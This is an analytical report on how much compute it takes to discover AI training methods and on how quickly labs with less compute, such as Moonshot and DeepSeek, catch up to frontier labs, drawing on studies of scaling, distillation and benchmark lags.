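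Half of the 36 methods took less than 10^21 FLOP to develop, a 300th of GPT-3's training compute. Nine took almost none. Most of those nine do the same calculation faster, so researchers can check that the results are as good without training a whole model. Developing them can still require many chips. Developing ZeRO, which spreads a training run's memory needs across many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Another method, for dividing a model among thousands of chips, took the equivalent of 480.

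Barnett therefore looked at hardware separately and found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the 36 methods. The original papers give enough detail to estimate the hardware for only 23 of them, and eight H100s would have been enough for 14 of those. The other 13 include several of the methods that used the most compute, so the 23 may not be representative. But eight H100s could have done the computing for four of the 13 within about seven weeks, if they had enough memory. That would bring the total to 18 of 36, which supports Barnett's figure. Four H100s, a generous estimate of what a typical academic has, would have been enough for 12 of the 23.

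Methods that took little compute to develop did not necessarily come from people with little compute. Barnett lists 29 of the methods as coming from industry and seven from academia. The Transformer shows that a small group could have run the experiments, but because it came from Google, it doesn't show that a small group would have had the idea.

### Newer methods took far more

Among methods that took a measurable amount of training, the compute used to discover a typical method grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The largest training runs grew fourfold to fivefold a year, so a typical discovery takes a shrinking fraction of the leader's compute. But a fixed budget buys only about 1.3 times as much compute each year, so for a group with flat funding, the compute needed for a typical discovery nearly doubles every year relative to what the group can buy.

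The next table converts some of Barnett's estimates into time on four H100s running at 30% of their top speed.

| Method | Year | Compute in the original paper | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 9 hours |
| Rotary position embedding (tells the model where each word stands) | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 | 22 hours |
| FlashAttention (makes better use of a chip's memory) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 6 days |
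| Chinchilla scaling laws (balance model size and data) | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | 3 years |
| Grouped-query attention (saves memory when a model writes) | 2023 | 2 × 10^21 | 18 days |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1 × 10^23 | 3 years |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several words ahead) | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | 10 years |

Eight of the 36 methods date from 2024. Seven of those took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than four H100s could do in a year. If new methods now require that much compute, the typical-compute view describes 2017 much better than the present.

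The requirement may have grown more slowly than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, outside groups' methods take longer to reach a leading model, so the newest entries in the catalogue come disproportionately from companies with plenty of chips. DeepSeek and Meta developed six of the eight methods from 2024 for use in their own models. Second, researchers tend to use the compute they have. Those with more hardware generally used more operations, and Barnett thinks that many could have managed with less.

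If the trends continued, the median new method in 2028 would require about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. That much compute is only 1/500 of what was used to train Grok 4, but it would take four H100s 26 years.

The catalogue also leaves out a lot of compute, because it covers only experiments that the original papers reported. It omits failed ideas, earlier work that a method built on, and later tests at larger scale. Suppose that for every idea that worked as well as the Transformer, 99 others tested with the same amount of compute failed. Together, the 100 ideas would have used 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still little for a big lab but would take four H100s more than a month. For a method that took 10^23 FLOP, the same failure rate would bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's training compute.

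Methods that closed labs keep secret are also missing, as are post-training methods, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Nobody outside the labs can say whether those methods took less compute to find. This is a serious gap because much of the progress since late 2024 has come from reasoning models.

### Did the biggest advances need a lot of compute?

Even if most methods take little compute to find, progress may depend on a few that take a lot. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished compute-independent methods, which give similar gains at every scale, from compute-dependent methods, which help little or even do harm with a small amount of compute but give large gains with more.

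They estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results. Two methods they classed as compute-independent, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a sensible range) and rotary position embedding, each gave a gain of about 1.7×. The compute-dependent methods gave much larger gains, 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts. The exception was multi-query attention, which saves memory and speeds up text generation but gives no gain in training.

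Henry Josephson, one of the researchers on that project, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He argued that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent methods accounted for perhaps 99% of the total gain. If so, researchers with little compute would miss nearly all of that gain.

One reader replied to Josephson that this was false. The Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose main runs took around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier training run. Their inventors had probably found them using even less compute. The reader thought a method didn't have to work equally well at small scale, as long as small experiments could show how well it would work in a large run.

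The reply is right about the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues took their 20× to 50× estimate from the original 2017 paper, in which a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP translated English into German better than any earlier system. The best of those systems had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could do the smaller run in about three hours. A small run was therefore enough to show that the Transformer was a big improvement, although a larger run improved the results further.

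Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. So most of the disagreement is about validation, where Josephson has a better case. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Josephson answered that the experiments labs now call "small" take dozens or hundreds of H100s. An experiment of that size may reveal a compute-dependent method without training a frontier model, but few independent researchers could afford it.

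The reader who disagreed with Josephson also conceded that the three famous examples might not be typical. Very large improvements are easy to spot, so people are likely to find them early and at small scale. Today's labs may depend more on small improvements that are harder to extrapolate.

Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. That is good evidence that a lab can predict how one training recipe will scale, but weaker evidence that it can use small runs to pick the better of two, since a slight error in either forecast could reverse their ranking.

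### What the Chicago experiments tested

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago also trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps, first without a given method and then with it. To calculate the gain, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps the model with the method took to match the final loss of the model without it.

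They did not test the Transformer against an older design, and they left out mixture of experts as too demanding. The only compute-dependent methods in the experiments were multi-query attention and sparse attention, which lets a model look back at only some of the earlier words. (The first version of the paper reported results for multi-query attention alone.)

| Method | Loss, 50M model | Gain, 50M model | Loss, 110M model | Gain, 110M model |
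|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.799 | 1.00 | 3.542 | 1.00 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |
| Three compute-independent methods together | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |

Both attention methods hurt the smaller model and had little net effect on the larger one, while the compute-independent methods helped both models. Sanderson and colleagues interpret these results as support for their classification.

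However, either the losses or the gains reported for the larger model must be wrong. Both attention methods reached a lower loss than the baseline ever did. By the study's definition, a method that beats the baseline within 50,000 steps has a gain of at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from clearly harmful to clearly helpful, which would support the classification better than the published gains do.

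Multi-query attention's loss was only 0.007 lower than the baseline's, a difference too small to mean much. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as the baseline, only faster, yet its loss in the larger model was 0.010 lower. Training loss is also the wrong way to judge multi-query attention, as the reader who criticised Josephson noted, because the method is meant to make a finished model write faster. In the original 2019 paper, it cut the time for each word or part of a word from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a saving that is fairly easy to predict from the amount of memory involved.

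The gains from methods classed as compute-independent also seem to depend on scale. Their combined gain fell from 3.5× to 1.8× when the model roughly doubled in size, though two sizes are too few to tell whether the decline would continue. The experiments show that a method's value can change with scale, but they provide very little evidence about whether the biggest advances took a lot of compute to find.

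### How one method can be worth 8× and 29×

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made the comparison that was missing. They trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* is a constant, and α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. They found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer.

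To get the avoidable part of the loss down to 3.4, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To get it down to 2.5, it needs 29 times as much. (An earlier version of the study gave the roughly sixfold and 26-fold gains that Epoch AI discussed.) The gap grows because the two designs pay different prices for the same improvement. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 multiplies the compute that a design needs by

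(3.4 / 2.5)^(1/α)

This is about 27 for the Transformer and about 98 for the LSTM. The LSTM's disadvantage therefore grows by a factor of 98 / 27, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29.

On these curves, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A group with much more compute can therefore benefit much more from the same method.

This makes the usual estimates of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models built in the same way but trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, assuming mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. The 63% comes from the growth in compute, so a forecaster who attributed it to a stream of new ideas would wrongly expect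 it to continue after compute stopped growing.

### Where did a 22,000-fold gain come from?

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure by running ablations on a small Transformer. They removed methods or replaced them with older ones, then measured how much more compute the model needed.

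Most of the individual changes gave a gain of less than 2×. Together with the switch from the LSTM, their separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the actual combined gain was 7.9× because their benefits partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They conclude that most of the gain appears only at larger scale. They extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, and got this breakdown.

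| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The gains in the first two rows both depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Ho's figure is still 6.5 times larger than the reconstructed total. The difference may be due to better data or to methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

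The exact numbers deserve little weight. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and that the way gains change with scale might itself be different at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

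The size of the efficiency gain to be explained is itself uncertain. Parker Whitfill has argued that Ho's method may overstate efficiency gains by about a factor of ten. If he is right, the actual gain was only about 2,200×, which is less than the reconstruction accounts for.

The conclusion that scale-dependent methods mattered most is more robust, since the two changes still accounted for most of the gain throughout the 25% test. Mixture of experts, the largest item under "everything else", may also be scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of its gain. One found 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other found 20× at 10^20 FLOP, both well above the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

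### A cheap discovery and an expensive one

The two big scale-dependent changes took very different amounts of compute to find. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The other change, which corrected a mistake about how to allocate training compute, took 2,600 times as much.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. By their formula, a developer with ten times as much compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow about equally. Their advice became known as Chinchilla scaling, after the name of their model.

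Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the gain from the correction. At 10^20 FLOP, the gain is only about 1.2×, so a group training small models would have benefited little from the new advice and could easily have missed that the old advice was wrong. The gain rises to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18× at 10^24 FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues used about 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's training compute, on the experiments behind their result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the correction took until 2022 because it required a series of very large runs and had not mattered much until developers were training models that big. This is the clearest case for the leader view in Barnett's catalogue, because a typical academic could not have made the discovery this way or gained much from it.

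But perhaps a small group could have corrected Kaplan's mistake in another way. Later researchers traced it partly to the small size of the models and partly to two errors in the analysis, which left out some of the parameters and used the same warm-up period for runs of every length. More careful small experiments might have come much closer to the right answer. This fits the view of Josephson's critic that good scaling analysis can replace large runs, although in this case nobody noticed the errors until someone had done the large runs.

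Small experiments can also make a bad idea look good. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought cites a paper on data filtering, which found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but hurts with enough compute.

The benefits of some methods don't appear in small models. Reasoning models, for example, learn from rewards for correct answers, so they have to get some answers right to begin with. Epoch AI thinks this training would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Someone who had the idea in 2019 could not have found out that it worked.

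Scale can also make discoveries easier. Forethought gives the example of a Transformer first invented in 2026. Even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that its inventor could hardly fail to notice. In 2017 the margin was smaller, so a researcher needed more skill to see it. If this is generally true, the leader's growing compute makes new methods easier to notice as well as more useful, and some of the large labs' apparent good judgement may come from their ability to run larger tests.

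### Better data at small scale

Better training data may be the best opportunity for people with little compute. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained small models using different combinations of model recipes and text collections, with one published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, which is hard to compare between models trained on different text.

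At 10^19 FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Four H100s could do a run of that size in a little over two hours, so a university group can test many ways to select text. The gains from better data were mostly the same whichever model recipe Patel and Han used.

However, the gains from better data may shrink in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model can store little of its training text, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, while a large model can benefit from much more of it. They also warn against concluding that work on model design mattered less. Much of that work let developers use more compute by keeping large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Experiments below 10^19 FLOP can hardly measure that benefit, and nearly all of it goes to the labs with the largest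 runs.

Data work can also take a lot of compute. One of the seven academic methods in Barnett's catalogue is a way to use high-quality text near the end of training. The research behind it used 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the Chinchilla experiments did.

### Who gains from a cheap discovery?

A small group can find a valuable method and gain very little from it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over about a decade gave an academic who trains models with 10^16 FLOP a gain of perhaps 20×, less than the 32× they attribute to better hardware. For developers at the compute frontier, they estimate that the gain from algorithmic progress was thousands or tens of thousands of times. If a method's benefit grows with scale, the labs with the largest training runs gain the most once they learn of it, no matter who invented it.

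This is why evidence can favour the typical-compute view on discovery and still favour the leader view on frontier capability. If a university group had published the Transformer, the best models of 2023 would have depended on an experiment that used little compute, but also on somebody scaling it up to a few hundred thousand times as much. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the Transformer would still have been useful, but its estimated gain would have been 77× instead of 352×.

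The views differ more over the supply of new methods. If small experiments reveal most good ideas, progress depends on how many capable people can run them, and growth in the leader's compute predicts it poorly. If researchers can recognise good ideas only at larger scales, the supply depends on the few labs that can run tests that large. Barnett's catalogue suggests that the first description fitted the years around 2017 fairly well. The growing amount of compute needed for each discovery, the Chinchilla case and Paino's experience suggest that the second has become more accurate, though probably less so for data than for model design.

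### Why labs spend so much on experiments

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took less than a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. If good ideas took as little compute to find as the Transformer did, labs might be expected to spend most of their research compute on training the final model.

Labs test ideas in stages. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said on a podcast in 2025 that researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the ones that work at medium scale, run larger experiments on those that still work, and finally add a set of new methods to the production model. Each test in the first stage takes little compute, but there are many of them. The later stages cover few ideas but use much more compute per test, and a lab can't skip them if some ideas look good only at small scale.

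Labs with bigger final runs have more reason to experiment, even with methods that give everybody the same percentage gain, because both mistakes and inefficiencies are more expensive in a bigger run. At Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million, a method that makes training 10% more efficient would save about $45 million on one run. If finding and checking the method took 10^25 FLOP, that would cost about $10 million at the same price per operation, leaving a net saving of about $35 million. A university group that trains a model for $10,000 would save only about $900 with the same method.

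Labs that copy others still need to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from the leaders.

Even people who think small experiments are enough expect experiment compute to matter. Josephson's critic guessed that a lab with a fifth of the compute and the same human researchers would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. The critic assumed that the rate of progress rises with the square root of compute, so a fifth of the compute would slow progress by a factor of about 2.2. Under the same assumption, quadrupling a lab's experiment compute would double its rate of progress.

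That gives the leader an advantage in finding methods that need little compute as well as those that need a lot, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, because it can test far more of them. At Grok 4's price per operation, the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute other than final training runs in 2024 would have bought about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if only a tenth of that went to testing new methods, it would have been enough for more than 3,000 projects as large as the median one from 2024 in Barnett's catalogue, while a typical academic would have had enough compute for about a third of one.

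Small groups might make up for this in numbers. If OpenAI used nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents for research other than final runs in 2025, matching that would take about 200,000 researchers with four H100s each. But unless they pooled their chips, none of them could run a test that needs more than four.

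## How quickly do labs with less compute catch up?

Labs with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute release models about as good as those the leaders released three to seven months earlier. The difference in compute alone would predict a longer delay, so these labs must be making up part of the gap in other ways.

Most measurements of how quickly labs catch up compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. Some companies with plenty of chips release open models, but many of the best ones come from Chinese labs with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic.

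### How long the lag is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open model's benchmark score and finds when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. Measuring only on release days therefore understates the average lag.

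The lag on release day shows no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been behind the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is longer than the four-month lag. One likely reason for the difference is that the frontier moves in jumps. The first closed model to pass an open model's score usually passes it by several points, and a lag counted from that date ignores the extra points.

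Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find a faster trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. It took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and five or six months in the agent era, and they conclude that the time halves with each era. Three durations are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model counts as the first of its era. Leaders also released models more often, every 51 days in the agent era compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. By the time an open model matched the first agent model, the leaders had released about three newer models, compared with about two in the reasoning era.

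The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI made up of cybersecurity tests. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had a score of 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, while the leading models in October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

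The lag can disappear on a single benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was better than Claude Fable 5 at finding known software flaws but worse at turning flaws into working attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

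### The gap in compute

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2026 that the top five American labs have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese labs. Estimates for the two countries as a whole are a little lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) gives a ratio of nine to one, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives about seven to one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which is also about seven to one. The estimate for labs is more useful here because a country's total includes chips that no AI developer uses.

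A lab with a small fleet of chips can still do a large training run, as xAI did with Grok 4. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses a similar point to explain why China kept producing competitive models under export controls. A chip shortage harms a whole industry more than any one training run, because the industry also has to run experiments and serve customers.

However, the known training runs also differ in compute by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 11 times as high. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI, 2 points below GPT-5. At the Llama 2 models' rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, it would have scored about 16 points below GPT-5. Moonshot thus made up about 14 points, which is a year of progress at the frontier, in the less than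 six months between the two releases.

Having more chips doesn't guarantee a shorter lag either. The best American open model in December 2026 was Ergo, from Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. By Raschka's measure it was 177 days behind, almost twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag.

### How long a lag should a tenfold gap cause?

If two labs use equally good methods and their effective compute grows at the same rate, the one with less compute reaches each level later by

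lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, because training runs grow fivefold and better methods make them three times as efficient. A tenfold gap in compute would then mean a lag of log(10) / log(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months. The threefold efficiency gain is an especially uncertain assumption.

Kimi's lag was three months. Effective compute grows 15× a year, or about 2× in three months, so a lab three months behind has about half the leader's effective compute. If it has a tenth of the leader's physical compute, it must have made up a factor of about 5 in some other way.

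The next table varies the growth rate and adds a lag of seven months. That is the upper end of Barry's range for cybersecurity, and also the time the frontier usually takes to gain 8 ECI points.

| Assumed yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from a tenfold gap alone | Factor made up if the lag is 3 months | Factor made up if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 17 months | 6.7× | 3.9× |
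| 10× | 12 months | 5.6× | 2.6× |
| 15× | 10 months | 5.1× | 2.1× |
| 30× | 8 months | 4.3× | 1.4× |

The result depends more on the choice of lag than on the growth rate. With a three-month lag, followers have made up at least a fourfold gap in every row, but with a seven-month lag the gap they have made up could be less than twofold.

The ECI gives a rough check that doesn't need a growth rate. If a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 15 points, a gap of 8 points corresponds to a 3.4-fold difference (10^(8/15)). Followers with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have reduced their effective disadvantage by a factor of about three. The 15-point figure comes from old and fairly small models, so this estimate is no more exact than those in the table, but it falls in the same range.

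The calculation already assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's. Under the 15-fold assumption, a follower that copied each of the leader's methods the day it came into use would still be ten months behind. To do better, it would need an advantage the leader lacks. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways labs with little compute might keep up, and similarly argues that a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

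### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives a lab a strong reason to look for methods that save compute. DeepSeek found a way to cut the memory a model needs while generating text, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute, and both became well known. A lab with small training runs can also take more risks on unusual designs, because it loses less money if a run fails. A leading lab about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one run has more reason to use methods that already work.

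However, labs need compute to find and test new methods, and some methods give larger gains in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts junior salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and concludes that the leaders probably have an advantage in inventing new methods.

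*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column by a Chinese technology commentator, reports that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's improvement to original design changes, including a new optimizer and a form of attention that needs less compute, and denies copying existing models. Moonshot has an obvious interest in saying so, but the design changes are real work that a lab can't get from another model's outputs. If the leading labs lack equally good methods, which outsiders can't check, these changes could well account for part of the compute gap that followers make up.

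### Copying the leaders' methods

Followers can learn how a leader's model works from papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having limited information.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek released its model 130 days later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little extra compute to teach it to reason. If the guess is about right, DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute as OpenAI.

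It is less clear how well R1 matched o1. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the reasoning era, the first version of R1 was 12 points behind on a scale where the era's best model scores 100. An improved version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1's preview. R1 started much closer than Llama 2 70B, which they found was almost 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

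Epoch AI doubts that copying favours followers very much, because leaders can copy too, most easily from open models, and researchers move between labs in both directions. Epoch AI may be understating the followers' advantage, since a lab that is behind has more to copy. For example, DeepSeek could learn from OpenAI that a whole new kind of training worked, which is more than the few efficient techniques OpenAI could learn in return.

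Even so, copying can at best make the two labs' methods equal. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need, say, three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Copying explains why followers don't fall steadily further behind in methods, but it can't easily explain a lag much shorter than the one calculated from compute alone.

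### Learning from the leaders' outputs

Distillation is different because it most helps labs that are behind. The leading lab can distil its own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but no other lab has a stronger model for it to learn from.

DeepSeek tested how well this works by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The sizes below count active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers.

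| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model has almost as many active parameters as R1, so it shows little about how much compute distillation saves. The 7-billion-parameter model, with a fifth of R1's active parameters, is more informative. It comes within 5 points of R1 on MATH but falls 22 points short on GPQA, where guessing alone would score 25%. Epoch AI likewise finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A lab that is catching up can therefore save far more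 compute if it wants one narrow skill than if it wants a generally capable model.

Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, whereas DeepSeek had used 14.8 trillion to pre-train R1's base model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens of them.

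Evidence on how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of skills is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large ones they come from. People comparing the answers of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, although the small model does much worse on some other tests. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from such cases that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

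Several-fold is about what the lag calculation requires. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are rough. A follower also can't get everything by distillation. To reason well in many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, and the follower has to supply the compute for that.

Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a small test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. American labs tightened their defences against distillation in the months before its release, so Chinese labs should have fallen further behind if they owed all their progress to Claude and GPT outputs. Instead, the lag shrank from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. 佘 reasonably takes this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Distillation may still have been important, since Moonshot could have used outputs from before the change or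 got around the new defences.

### The same result with less compute

The compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls quickly. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and scores 126 on the ECI. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took a fifth as much compute and scores 142.

Mertens and colleagues report a much larger fall in the compute needed for a modest level of performance. Among major developers, the least training compute used by a model that scored 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. Including small developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure compares Google's Flan UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4. In their regression, methods that all developers share and Nvidia's own advantage contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall.

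But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what remained to imitate the original, using about 94 billion tokens. The study's figure of 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP is six times 4.2 billion parameters times 94 billion tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to train the original model. By the same formula, that took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Flan UL2 took. The 50-fold saving is real for a lab that already has a stronger model to cut down, but it is little evidence of what a lab would save if it had to train everything itself.

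### Why the true lag may be longer

Benchmarks probably make labs with less compute look closer to the leaders than they are. A lab can raise its score on a public benchmark by building practice tasks that closely resemble it, without improving its model as much at other work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those.

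The leaders also have unreleased models. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. If Anthropic also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was trained, then Moonshot's model was about 207 days behind Anthropic's private models. At 15-fold growth, that lag would mean that Moonshot had made up only about a factor of two. Followers also test their models before release, so the 114-day correction is probably too large.

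Withholding a model can also slow followers, because they can't train on its outputs (distillation). Anthropic argues that the United States could keep its lead by limiting distillation and Chinese labs' access to chips. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from such limits.

### Who sets the date of first arrival?

Short lags make the leader's compute a worse predictor of who will have a given capability. Despite OpenAI's advantage in chips, Moonshot reached GPT-5's ECI score only about eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. A forecast of when a capability will be widely available can take the date when a leader reaches it and add some months. The number of months to add hardly depends on exactly how many chips the leader has.

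Leading labs still seem to determine when a capability first appears. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a leading lab makes an advance, jumps ahead, and then loses its lead as others work out what it did. A closed lab started each of the three eras they identify. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, similarly describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

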